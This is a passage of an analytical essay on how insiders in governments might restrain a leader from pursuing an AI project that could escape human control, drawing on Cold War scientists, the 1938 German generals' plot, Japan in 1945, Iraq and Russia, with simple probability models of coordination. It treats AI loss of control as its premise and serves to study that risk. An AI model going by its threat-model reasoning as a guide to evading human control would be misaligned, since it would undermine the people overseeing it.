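American scientists could speak freely, but they had to compete with many other groups for the government's attention, so they influenced policy more slowly than their Soviet counterparts. By von Hippel's account, President Lyndon Johnson gave in to political pressure in 1967 and approved a national missile defence. Scientists criticised it, but Congress started listening to them only after the army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities and the residents objected. Richard Nixon then traded the unpopular system for limits on the Soviet one.

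Insiders in a democracy may therefore need public support before their warnings have much effect. In the Soviet Union a private conversation with the right person could be enough, but a decision one leader had made quickly was also easy to reverse. In March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons. He abandoned the policy on 30 September, ten days after Pugwash scientists held a press conference in Vienna to publicise their declaration against the arms race.

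The paradox offers limited encouragement for the insider strategy. Centralisation helped the scientists because they could change policy by convincing the leader. The insider strategy is meant for a leader who has heard the warning and wants to gamble anyway, and in a highly centralised state few other people can change that decision.

### Velikhov, Gorbachev and the 1985 moratorium

In December 1984 the party invited the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, to join Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became the Soviet leader three months later, and Velikhov became a close adviser. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without waiting for the United States. This was the first arms control initiative Gorbachev announced.

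Scientists then helped make the moratorium believable. Because countries can test underground, an American official might suspect the Soviet Union of cheating. In October 1985 Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own system for detecting explosions. The following May, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, offered to run seismic stations jointly with the Soviet Academy near both countries' test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. By 9 July, American seismologists had arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment.

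*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), the source of this account, was written by three physicists who took part in the events or worked closely with Velikhov. They may overrate their own importance, but the dates alone illustrate Evangelista's paradox well. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests within five months of taking office. The US House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. Ronald Reagan did not want to join the moratorium, and it took another six years to find enough Senate votes to stop American testing.

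The moratorium was also a credible signal, because the Soviet Union gave up its own tests for more than a year. American scientists could check that it was keeping its word, and this impressed many members of the House. But the moratorium did not restrain Reagan, and it ended after 1986 without the United States joining it.

Velikhov and his colleagues had an easier time with missile defence. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Around the same time, a powerful figure in the Soviet missile industry proposed putting interceptors into orbit. Velikhov took part in official reviews that pointed out the weaknesses of such systems. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led studies that recommended much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying Reagan's programme.

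The advice about countermeasures may be more useful to the insider strategy than the warnings about nuclear war. In the earlier formula, a leader's willingness to gamble depends partly on *s*, the value of the status quo. Sagdeev's group raised *s* by telling Soviet leaders that they could remain secure without joining a new arms race. An insider who opposes a dangerous AI project would have a better chance if they also offered a plan for defending the country without it.

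It is hard to say how much of Gorbachev's policy was due to the scientists. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, attributes the moratorium at least partly to the scientists and international groups who promoted such ideas, and says it did not come from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. But Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting disarmament. He thought the arms industries had too much power over nuclear policy in both countries, and the arms race was expensive for a weak Soviet economy. He kept Velikhov close and gave his projects political backing, but a different leader could have listened to the man who wanted interceptors in orbit.

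### Leaders who wanted to go ahead

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of Soviet nuclear scientists that he would resume nuclear tests, which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had suspended in 1958. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, warned him in a note that new tests would mainly benefit the United States and endanger the test-ban negotiations. At the meal after the meeting, Khrushchev told Sakharov in front of the other guests to leave politics to the politicians. The tests resumed on 1 September. In October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, which Sakharov had also helped design.

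Sakharov had many of the advantages that the insider strategy calls for. He understood the danger, had proved his loyalty, did work the state valued and could put his case directly to the leader. Nobody had to persuade him, and no foreigner was involved. But his colleagues did not join his objections, and he continued to work on the bomb. Khrushchev could ignore him without consequence. As von Hippel notes, Khrushchev also ignored his pleas for fewer high-yield tests, and Sakharov eventually became a dissident.

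In 1963 Khrushchev agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Von Hippel counts Sakharov among the scientists who contributed to that treaty. By then, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the Soviet and American governments, and the treaty let them keep testing underground. Sakharov may have had some influence on Khrushchev once Khrushchev could agree without giving up much.

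Biological weapons are a worse case for the strategy, because the scientists appeared to have succeeded. Pugwash set up a study group on these weapons in 1964, and Millionshchikov's report listed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that owed something to Pugwash. The convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. The Soviet government signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued until the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

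Scientists with access to the leadership also encouraged the programme. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist who, like Velikhov after him, became a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, urged Soviet leaders to use new genetic engineering methods to make better weapons. He was able to do this because he had the same kind of respect that allowed other scientists to argue for restraint.

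Brezhnev's government signed the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the Soviet Union largely observed the first but massively violated the second. Satellites could see the large radars and launch sites that a national missile defence needs. When the Soviet Union built a radar in Siberia where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, the United States noticed, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and began to tear the radar down. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like any other laboratory. Influential advisers had also promised Soviet leaders results from biological weapons, while missile defences had mostly disappointed.

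An AI project partly resembles both. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. A leader who expects AI to bring dominance also has a much stronger reason to cheat than one who is giving up a disappointing missile defence. Scientists could persuade a government to sign an agreement on AI and never learn that other scientists were breaking it.

Evangelista also doubts how much of the Soviet experience would apply to China, even for nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, which made restraint attractive, whereas China's has been growing relative to America's. Soviet and American scientists rarely met, so their contacts attracted leaders' attention, while Chinese and American scientists meet much more often. He asks whether Chinese scientists have similar access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow the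 scientists' advice if the security establishment objected.

Pugwash is good evidence for the premise that insiders can be persuaded, at least when they are scientists who meet repeatedly and can check the argument for themselves. It is much weaker evidence for the premise that insiders can act on what they have learned. The scientists advised their leaders, and the leaders who took the advice were looking for an agreement, doubted that the weapon would work or wanted to end the arms race. The scientists did not stop Khrushchev, who wanted his nuclear weapons tests in 1961, or Brezhnev's government, which wanted its biological weapons.

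## Foreign attempts to turn officers and officials against a leader

The Pugwash scientists could offer arguments but had no means of threatening anyone. Governments have often threatened or tempted the people around a hostile leader. Writers on coercion call a leader's core supporters the power base. Coercion aimed at the power base threatens or reassures these supporters so that they press the leader to yield.

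Broad sanctions and the bombing of cities punish the population in the hope that public misery will force a change. A leader with a small winning coalition can let the public suffer and keep paying the coalition's members. Killing the leader doesn't require anyone's cooperation inside the regime, but the successor may continue the same policy. Coercion aimed at the power base leaves the leader in office and tries to ensure that they will lose supporters if they refuse to give in.

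The insider strategy would mostly warn insiders about a danger rather than threaten them. But it still works only if they conclude that they would be better off if the leader yielded, and act on that conclusion. Past attempts at coercion are therefore useful evidence, although none involved a technology that nobody could control.

### Why a threat needs a promise

A threat gives an insider reason to press the leader to yield only if yielding would make the insider's punishment less likely. Let *d* be the chance that the insider is punished if the leader resists, *c* the chance if the leader yields, and *K* the harm to the insider from being punished. The insider's incentive to press for yielding is (*d* − *c*) × *K*, the amount by which yielding would reduce the insider's expected harm.

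The threat of sanctions gives an official less reason to want the leader to yield if the official expects the sanctions to continue anyway. A promise that yielding will end the punishment is called an assurance, and governments tend to spend much less effort on it than on the threat. Suppose sanctions would do an official 100 units of harm, and are certain if the leader resists. If the official sees a 20 per cent chance that they would continue even if the leader yielded, yielding would reduce the expected harm by 80 units. If the official puts that chance at 90 per cent, yielding would reduce it by only 10. Doubling the sanctions would raise this reduction to 20, whereas a believable promise to lift them would raise it to nearly 100.

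### Germany, 1938

On 28 May 1938 Hitler told senior generals that he was determined to wipe Czechoslovakia off the map. The army had to be ready by 1 October. Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army general staff, wrote memoranda that summer arguing that other powers would join the war and that Germany could not win it. On 4 August the army's senior commanders met to hear his case, and nearly all accepted it. One of the two dissenters told Hitler about the meeting. Beck resigned two weeks later but agreed to keep his resignation secret, so it lost most of its effect.

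Beck's successor, Franz Halder, was in touch with a group around Hans Oster, the deputy head of military intelligence, that planned to overthrow Hitler if he ordered the invasion. In this case the insiders approached the foreigners. They already believed in the danger and wanted Britain to prove it to everyone else. Before he resigned, Beck asked the landowner Ewald von Kleist to bring back from London firm proof that Britain would fight, and said an open pledge to help Czechoslovakia would do. Kleist told a senior British official that if Britain and France held firm, Germany would have a new system of government within 48 hours. On 7 September Theo Kordt, a diplomat at the German embassy, asked the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, for a public statement.

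Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, thought much of what Kleist said should be discounted. Kleist reminded him of the Jacobites, who had plotted from France to restore the deposed King James II. Chamberlain had some reason for doubt, because the plotters wanted a British pledge whether or not they would act. Their promise of a coup was therefore little evidence that they would attempt one.

Chamberlain also had a recent reason to distrust warnings. In May, after a false alarm about German troop movements, the British government had warned Germany that Britain might be drawn into a war. Much of the world concluded that Hitler had backed down, although he had not yet planned to attack. He gave his speech to the generals a week later. In September the cabinet decided to send him another strong warning, partly on the advice of a senior German diplomat. The British ambassador, Nevile Henderson,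 objected and got his way, according to a letter in the notes to *The Question of Western Allied Co-operation with the German Anti-Nazi Conspiracy, 1938–1944* (Hoffmann 1991).

Chamberlain chose to negotiate in person. McMenamin (2014), in the Churchill journal *Finest Hour*, blames him for saving Hitler from a serious coup. When Chamberlain announced on 14 September that he would fly to Germany, the plotters lost heart. They recovered when Hitler raised his demands a week later. In the early hours of 28 September, a raiding party of about fifty men collected weapons in Berlin, where at most 15 SS men guarded the Chancellery at any one time. Hitler had given the Czechs until two o'clock that afternoon, but a few minutes before the deadline he invited Britain, France and Italy to a conference at Munich, which gave him the disputed territory without a war.

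It is uncertain whether a firmer British line would have led the generals to act. They had stated their condition for acting and made real preparations, and the plot included the commander of the Berlin military district and the head of the city's police. However, most of the evidence comes from the plotters themselves, who had every reason after the war to emphasize their resistance, as Churchill pointed out even though he believed them. The German journal APuZ (1954) questioned how far Hans Gisevius, one of the main witnesses, could still be trusted after important parts of his book had turned out to be misleading. The historian Tim Bouverie thinks the plot was probably a fantasy, a view that McMenamin (2019), in *Bouverie's Chamberlain*, finds inexplicable. Even the timing depends on hearsay. Spartacus Educational's *Franz Halder* reproduces a politician's memoir, in which a British interrogator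 is reported as saying that Halder told him he had called off the plot when he heard of Chamberlain's flight.

Halder's later conduct gives more reason for doubt. In the autumn of 1939, with Britain and France already at war with Germany, he again considered a coup to prevent an attack in the west. He abandoned it in November after Hitler raged at the army's commander-in-chief about defeatism in the general staff.

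A firmer line might also have stopped Hitler without a coup. On 27 September, after a British envoy had warned him and the Royal Navy had mobilised, he told Hermann Göring that the English fleet might shoot after all. The plotters planned to act only when he ordered an attack, and Gisevius recalled worrying that Hitler would back down and leave them without a pretext. A public pledge in August could well have restrained Hitler, which is all the insider strategy is meant to do, but it is much less certain that it would have removed him.

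Munich did lasting damage to the cautious generals' credibility. Suppose Beck's theory was that each of Hitler's adventures had an 80 per cent chance of starting a war with the western powers, and Hitler's was that the chance was 20 per cent. An officer who thought the two theories equally likely at the start of 1938 would give Beck's a probability of 20 per cent after Germany took Austria in March without a war, and about 6 per cent after Munich also ended without one.

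Chamberlain seems not to have noticed this. In May 1939 he told his sister that Hitler's generals would not let him risk a major war. That September Hitler ordered the invasion of Poland, and the generals carried it out.

### Japan, 1945

On 8 May 1945, the day the war in Europe ended, the American naval intelligence officer Ellis Zacharias began broadcasting to Japan's leaders by radio, in Japanese. He had lived in Tokyo and knew several senior Japanese personally. His broadcasts were aimed at the officials and admirals who wanted to end the war but faced an army that did not. He tried to convince them that the unconditional surrender the Allies were demanding would not mean the destruction or enslavement of the Japanese people.

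On 21 July he went further and said that Japan could surrender with the benefits of the Atlantic Charter. The Charter, a British and American declaration of 1941, promised people the right to choose their own form of government, so his offer suggested that Japan might keep its emperor. That mattered more to these officials than almost anything else.

At least one important insider, the foreign minister Togo Shigenori, was listening. On 25 July he telegraphed his ambassador in Moscow that the American reference to the Charter deserved particular attention, and that Japan could not accept unconditional surrender but would not object to peace on the basis of the Charter. American codebreakers read the telegram. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which promised that Japanese soldiers could go home and that the occupation would end, but did not mention the emperor. The prime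 minister publicly dismissed it.

Zacharias later claimed that Japan had been ready to surrender and that the United States had bungled the chance. The historian Richard Frank disagrees, and has the better evidence. On 18 July Japan's ambassador in Moscow suggested accepting the Allied terms if Japan could keep its imperial system, and Togo rejected the idea three days later. So even a leading member of the peace party would not, or could not, accept the terms in July with that assurance alone.

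By the night of 9 August, the United States had dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had entered the war, but the six members of Japan's supreme war council were still split. Three wanted to surrender if the emperor could stay, and three insisted on further conditions, including that Japan disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals. The emperor sided with the first group. Historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to persuade him, and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa makes a strong case for the Soviet attack. Few think the broadcasts played more than a minor part.

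An American message to Japan had a traceable effect in August 1945. Japan had offered to surrender, Washington had replied ambiguously about the emperor's future, and the Japanese government was arguing about the reply in secret. American aircraft then dropped leaflets describing the offer and the reply. On the morning of 14 August the emperor's closest adviser, Kido Koichi, saw one and feared that soldiers who read it would revolt. He urged the emperor to call a meeting at once, and the emperor ordered the surrender that day. Some junior officers tried to seize the palace that night, but their seniors refused to join them.

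The leaflets sped up a decision that the emperor already favoured. They also nearly had the opposite effect, because information that strengthens cautious insiders can also reach reckless ones.

### Iraq in the 1990s

The clearest argument for coercing a power base comes from American policy towards Saddam Hussein. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations demanded that it give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept it under severe sanctions. RAND's *Coercing Saddam Hussein* (1998) argued that Saddam could be coerced, which many observers doubted by then. It noted that he had backed down several times, for example when he withdrew troops from the Kuwaiti border in 1994, and concluded that the best target was his relationship with his power base. A longer study by Byman and Waxman (2000) agreed, and found that military strikes and other pressure had forced concessions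 when they threatened this relationship.

According to The Washington Institute's *Building toward Crisis* (1998), a summary of a talk by the historian Amatzia Baram, Saddam relied on his family, several tribes, the ruling Ba'ath party, and the army and security services. When one of these groups weakened, he leaned on another. He revived the party after the 1991 war to make up for trouble in his family and among the tribes, and in 1995 he dismissed two half-brothers and a cousin from senior posts.

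Baram also thought that the loyalty of Saddam's supporters depended on whether he seemed to be winning. His army's successful attack on the Kurdish city of Irbil in 1996 restored morale in the Republican Guard, his elite force. In 1997 and 1998 he started confrontations over weapons inspections, which strengthened him at home because he won concessions. Above all, he needed to convince his supporters that the sanctions would soon end.

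American forces captured recordings of Saddam's meetings when they invaded Iraq in 2003. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based largely on these recordings, finds that he and his advisers took the threats seriously and wanted relief from the sanctions. Saddam ordered the destruction of his chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but he tried to hide how large the programmes had been because he and his advisers feared that each new admission would bring more punishment.

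In the meetings the study quotes, the advisers argue about how much to admit, but none threatens to desert Saddam if he refuses to comply. They seem to have shared his view of the problem, and he could protect them from most of the hardship of sanctions. Even officials with permission to disclose information sometimes held back for fear of angering him.

The most important defector was Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run much of the weapons effort. In May 1995 he advised Saddam not to reveal that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In August he fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors about it. Saddam's government, unsure what else he might say, then handed over a large store of documents, which it pretended to have found on his chicken farm. The CIA later judged that the handover had been a genuine attempt to disclose the truth, but at the time Western governments took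 it as proof of how well Iraq could lie.

Neither Kamil nor the regime gained much from these disclosures. Kamil returned to Iraq in February 1996 with a promise of pardon and was killed within days. The sanctions continued, and in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that they should not end merely because Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek the overthrow of Saddam's government. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he stopped cooperating with the inspectors. In the earlier formula, *c* had risen nearly to the level of *d*.

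The records therefore support only part of RAND's argument. Pressure did affect Saddam, but the records contain little evidence that his supporters forced him to act, and by the late 1990s a supporter who urged him to comply could not have told him what he would gain. The study acknowledges that its theory fails to explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in late 2002, when he had no weapons left to hide but even less reason to expect relief.

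### The warnings to Iraqi commanders in 2003

In 2003 the United States tried to separate Saddam Hussein from his officers before and during the invasion of Iraq. On 17 March, George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. In the same speech, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, he urged soldiers and intelligence officers not to "fight for a dying regime that is not worth your own life". He promised to tell units how to avoid being attacked. He told them not to obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction, and said that following orders would be no defence at a war crimes trial.

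Aircraft dropped 19 million leaflets before the ground war in Iraq and another 31 million during it. One, reproduced in Psywarrior's *No-Fly Zone Warning Leaflets to Iraq*, showed soldiers in gas masks and warned that unit commanders would be held accountable for using chemical or biological weapons. American agencies also faxed and emailed senior Iraqi officers and called their private numbers.

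The callers spoke such fluent Arabic that the officials did not believe they were working for the Americans. The officials suspected a loyalty test by Saddam's security services and refused to cooperate, according to interviews reported in *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (Hosmer, 2007). Some stopped using the telephone, which at least made it harder for them to organise the country's defence.

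Most of the army's roughly 350,000 men then went home, and only about 7,000 surrendered. Many officers let their soldiers leave or told them to. Hosmer attributes the desertions mainly to air attacks, the certainty of defeat and the troops' unwillingness to die for Saddam. He finds it hard to say how much the leaflets contributed. One divisional commander said the accuracy of the leaflet drops frightened his men, because the next aircraft could drop bombs in the same place.

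When soldiers deserted matters more for the insider strategy than how many did. They stayed at their posts while they expected Saddam to survive and punish deserters, and left once they thought he was finished. No group of officers pressed him for concessions before the war, although many knew they could not win it. They told him their forces were ready because they were afraid to say anything else. Saddam expected no more than air strikes.

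Iraq used no chemical or biological weapons after the warnings against them. In April an American general, Vincent Brooks, gave part of the credit to "influence against decision-makers". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Issued Warning on Threat of Possible Iraqi WMD Use* pointed out that Iraq might instead have few such weapons or none, and investigators later established that it had none ready to use.

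The 2003 war cannot show whether the warnings worked. Iraq had no chemical weapons, so it would have used none whether its commanders had all resolved to disobey or had all ignored the leaflets. A test would require a leader who had the weapons and wanted to use them, along with some record of a commander refusing, or of the leader holding back because he expected a refusal.

The treatment of Iraqi officers after the invasion may have made later warnings less persuasive, because officers elsewhere who hear a similar appeal can find out about it. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior Ba'ath party members from public employment. Officers who had stood aside, as Bush asked, lost their careers along with those who had fought.

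### Russia from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on hundreds of wealthy Russians and officials, freezing bank accounts and seizing yachts. One aim was to punish people who had profited from Vladimir Putin's rule. Some Western politicians also hoped that the rich would turn against the war and press him to stop it.

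The tycoons had much less influence over Putin than this approach required. Mikhail Fridman, a banker whom the European Union sanctioned within days, said it was foolish to expect him to talk Putin out of the war. Putin could take the tycoons' companies and they had no power to remove him from office, so the premise of dependence, one of the five, failed.

Russians who considered breaking with the Kremlin could see that speaking out brought immediate losses at home and only slow relief from Western sanctions. Oleg Tinkov, who had founded one of Russia's largest private banks, denounced the war in April 2022 and soon afterwards sold his share of the bank for what he said was 3 per cent of its real value. Britain had put him under sanctions in March 2022 and did not lift them until July 2023. Arkady Volozh, a founder of the internet company Yandex, called the invasion barbaric in August 2023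 but stayed on the European Union's sanctions list for another seven months.

Most of the wealthy Russians under sanctions kept quiet. Those who had lost their houses and accounts abroad had more reason to protect what they owned at home, and that required Putin's goodwill. Forbes counted 117 Russian billionaires in 2021, 83 just after the invasion of Ukraine and 140 in 2025. Some had made money by cheaply buying the businesses of departing foreign companies. Sanctions seem to have made these people more dependent on Putin, though not necessarily more loyal to him.

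Putin had also deliberately involved his officials. Three days before the invasion, he made the members of his Security Council go on television and endorse, one by one, his recognition of two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Anyone who later wanted to abandon the policy would have to explain that endorsement. A few officials left, including Anatoly Chubais, a presidential envoy. The only armed challenge came in June 2023 from Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company. He was in a dispute with the defence ministry over control of his troops, and foreign pressure had little to do with it. He died in a plane crash two months later.

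Western governments spoke to military and intelligence chiefs separately, mostly to prevent escalation. The Russian defence minister and the chief of the general staff refused American calls in the first weeks of the war, but were talking by May 2022. In October, when Russian forces were retreating and American officials feared Putin might use a nuclear weapon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke to his Russian counterpart twice in three days. In November the director of the CIA met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons.

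Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, although unlike Iraq in 2003, it had the weapons to use. Putin may never have intended to use one. He also had other reasons not to, such as public objections from China and India and doubts about what a nuclear strike would achieve on the battlefield. Nobody has produced evidence that his generals argued him out of it. The contacts show that rivals' military chiefs can discuss a catastrophic risk during a war, at least when their leaders know about the conversation.

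There are no captured Russian archives, and people who depend on Putin would hide their doubts. Saddam's officers also looked loyal until the spring of 2003.

### Assurances, recent successes and the size of the demand

The table compares what outsiders offered, how well the leader had been doing and what yielding would have meant for the regime.

| Case | Assurance to insiders | Leader's recent record | What yielding would have meant | What insiders did |
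|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1938 | None, though the plotters mainly wanted a British threat | Territory gained without war | Giving up a conquest | Prepared a coup and dropped it |
| Japan, 1945 | Survival of the nation, with the emperor's position unclear | Heavy defeats | The end of military rule, perhaps of the throne | Remained divided until the emperor decided |
| Iraq, 1990s | An end to sanctions, which they gradually stopped believing in | Poor until 1996, then better | At first disarmament, later Saddam's removal | Advised on what to disclose |
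| Iraq, 2003 | Safety for units that did not fight | Imminent defeat | The end of the regime | Deserted once the invasion began |
| Russia, from 2022 | Slow and uncertain relief from sanctions | No quick victory, but firm control at home | Giving up the war, with Putin's own future unclear | Mostly stayed silent |

Japan was the only case in which insiders helped to change a government's central decision, and they did so after defeats that put far more pressure on the government than any foreign message. These cases are too few to separate the effect of an assurance from the effect of losing a war, but they can show how attempts go wrong.

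Demands that threaten a whole regime tend to drive insiders back to their leader. An Iraqi minister in 1992 could favour disarmament and still expect to keep his post, but once the United States wanted the whole regime gone, supporting its demands would have meant supporting his own downfall. A warning about AI has an advantage if it asks for something a government can grant and survive, such as giving up one dangerous method of training. The sender can easily lose this advantage. In March 2022, Joe Biden said that Putin "cannot remain in power". His staff quickly denied that he was calling for regime change, but Russian officials had no particular reason to believe them.

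The leader's successes are harder to deal with, because an AI project with a real risk of disaster will usually produce a run of successes first. Beck's credibility suffered because he had treated a wider war as nearly certain. A scientist who gives a more modest estimate loses much less. Suppose a scientist says each new system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the leader says the chance is 1 per cent, and an official thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right. After one system works safely, the official still gives the scientist's estimate a 48 per cent chance of being right. After five, the figure is 38 per cent. So a warning should state the risk as the scientist actually estimates it, even if a larger number would get more attention at first.

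A rival government would have to promise to restrain its own AI development as well as to keep the insiders safe, because many insiders would support a pause only if the rival paused too. Promises to individuals, such as asylum or relief from sanctions, are easier to make but can ruin the people who receive them. A general who argues for caution after a foreign government has offered him a safe retirement will look as if he has been bribed. A promise made openly to his whole country would help his case without giving his colleagues that reason to distrust him.

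## What convinced insiders can do, and how a leader can stop or replace them

An insider who believes that an AI project could escape human control can oppose it in several ways, but those that put the most pressure on the leader are usually the most dangerous to try. Leaders expect such opposition. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, note that insiders remove dictators far more often than popular uprisings do, so a dictator has good reason to watch colleagues more closely than the public.

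### From advice to removal

Advice is usually the safest course. Anyone with access to the leader can give it, and it may be enough if the leader has only underestimated the danger. In October 1962, the Soviet leadership was waiting to hear what John F. Kennedy would say about the missiles in Cuba. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, urged his colleagues to hold off until one in the morning to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using atomic weapons. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, everyone also agreed to recall the ships that had not yet reached Cuba.

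Malinovsky was speaking to people who wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Advisers who depend entirely on the leader tend to keep bad news to themselves. Frantz and Ezrow argue that personalist dictators get the worst military intelligence for this reason. These dictators pick advisers too weak to threaten them, who are often less competent and afraid to report anything unwelcome.

Delay is harder to punish than open refusal because it looks like ordinary caution. A scientist can ask to repeat a safety test, or an official can return a request for more electricity to get another signature. Either could hold up the training of a new system. Officers have little to do with training, but they can find reasons not to connect the finished system to weapons. Delay only postpones the leader's gamble by a few months unless something else happens in the meantime, such as a pause by the rival or the discovery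 of a better method of control.

Open refusal suits people the leader cannot quickly replace, who are often scientists. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The employees used their power to restore a leader, and researchers will not necessarily use such power to promote caution. Officers can refuse too, as members of the KGB's Alpha unit did in August 1991. They would not storm the Russian parliament for the men who had seized power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed.

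An insider can also inform others. Scientists have the test results, and officials know which of their colleagues should see them. Informing colleagues doesn't slow a project by itself, but it can persuade people who will. Informing the public or a foreign government is much more dangerous and usually ends the insider's access. In 1968 Andrei Sakharov let an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom circulate, and after it appeared abroad the Soviet government barred him from weapons work.

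Removing the leader is the most dangerous course. It normally requires officers, security chiefs or the senior members of a ruling party, and scientists can contribute little. It stops the AI project only if the successor wants to stop it.

### Ten insiders, six needed

All of these actions except advice work much better if several people take them together. Suppose a leader depends on ten insiders and will abandon an AI project if at least six of them refuse to continue. If fewer refuse, the leader punishes them and carries on. An insider who is thinking of refusing needs at least five of the other nine to do the same. If each of them joins with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of success is

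P = Σ C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 9

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of nine. If *p* is 0.5, success has a 50 per cent chance. At 0.3 the chance is about 10 per cent, and at 0.7 it is about 90 per cent. A fairly small change in what insiders expect of one another can turn a hopeless attempt into a promising one.

Suppose that punishment would be four times as bad for an insider as success would be good. Leaving aside the temptation to let others take the risk, the insider should join only if the chance of success is at least 80 per cent. That requires each colleague to join with a probability of about 0.64. If all ten insiders think each colleague has only a 0.5 probability of joining, none of them joins, and each sees nine apparently loyal colleagues.

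Insiders who privately doubt the project may therefore still fail to act. Suppose all ten have secretly concluded that it is too dangerous, but each thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that any given colleague agrees. Even if everyone who agreed would join, each would put the chance of success at only 27 per cent, so nobody acts. Then a scientist presents alarming test results at a meeting that all ten attend. Each now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that any given colleague is convinced and will join. This raises the apparent chance of success to 98 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about the project.

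Sending ten insiders the same test results in sealed letters would do much less, because each would know about the danger without knowing that the others knew. Economists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Coups also depend on common knowledge. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues that most soldiers want to be on the winning side, which is why plotters hurry to seize the radio station and announce that they have already won.

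Without a shared warning, somebody has to ask colleagues whether they share the same concerns. If each of nine colleagues has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the conversation, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one will. It took only one person to inform Hitler of the generals' doubts in 1938.

The example assumes that the nine colleagues decide independently, but real insiders watch the same events and one another. If they all join or all stay out, the chance of success equals the chance that any one of them joins, whether that is 30 or 70 per cent. A group like this is less predictable than the first set of figures suggests, which may tempt a few brave people to try and may also worry the leader.

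### Khrushchev's colleagues act two years late

In October 1964, the people around Nikita Khrushchev removed him without violence. He had earlier taken an enormous risk by putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. His removal gives the insider strategy only limited support, because it came two years after the crisis.

Most members of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, had already voted to remove Khrushchev in June 1957, for other reasons. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do that. The defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, provided aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov.

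The plotters of 1964 were more careful and spent months winning over regional party officials. The head of the KGB joined them, which deprived Khrushchev of the service that should have warned him. They called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea, spent hours accusing him and had replaced him by the evening of 14 October.

Cuba was one of many charges against Khrushchev. In Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, his son Sergei recalls that it came up together with Suez and relations with China. A Reuters report of 30 October 1964, preserved by Papers Past, describes a party dossier of 29 allegations, in which errors over Cuba and Suez are listed together. Others concern his quarrel with Mao Zedong, his habit of making decisions alone and his conduct on a visit to Scandinavia. According to Time's *A Hard Day's Night*, the party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, complained about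 boring speeches and about jobs for Khrushchev's son-in-law.

Outsiders did not know which of these complaints mattered. By December 1964 the CIA had collected many explanations for Khrushchev's fall but could not identify one as clearly authentic. His deputies may have acted mainly because they thought he was about to replace them. His fall was not inevitable. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues from newer archival sources that Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures and that the plotters themselves considered the attempt very risky.

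Khrushchev defended himself by saying that the leadership had made these decisions collectively. He reproached his colleagues for lacking courage, because each had tried to outdo the others in agreeing with him. He had a point, since National Security Archive's *Session of 22-23 October 1962* (2022) lists Leonid Brezhnev, Suslov and Dmitry Polyansky among those present as the crisis broke. Two years later, Suslov and Polyansky were among Khrushchev's harshest accusers, and Brezhnev replaced him.

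They could wait because the gamble had not ended in war. If people lose control of AI permanently, insiders may have no later meeting at which to blame the leader. If a project has a 10 per cent chance each year of ending in permanent loss of control, and insiders need two years to organise, there is a 19 per cent chance that they will be too late.

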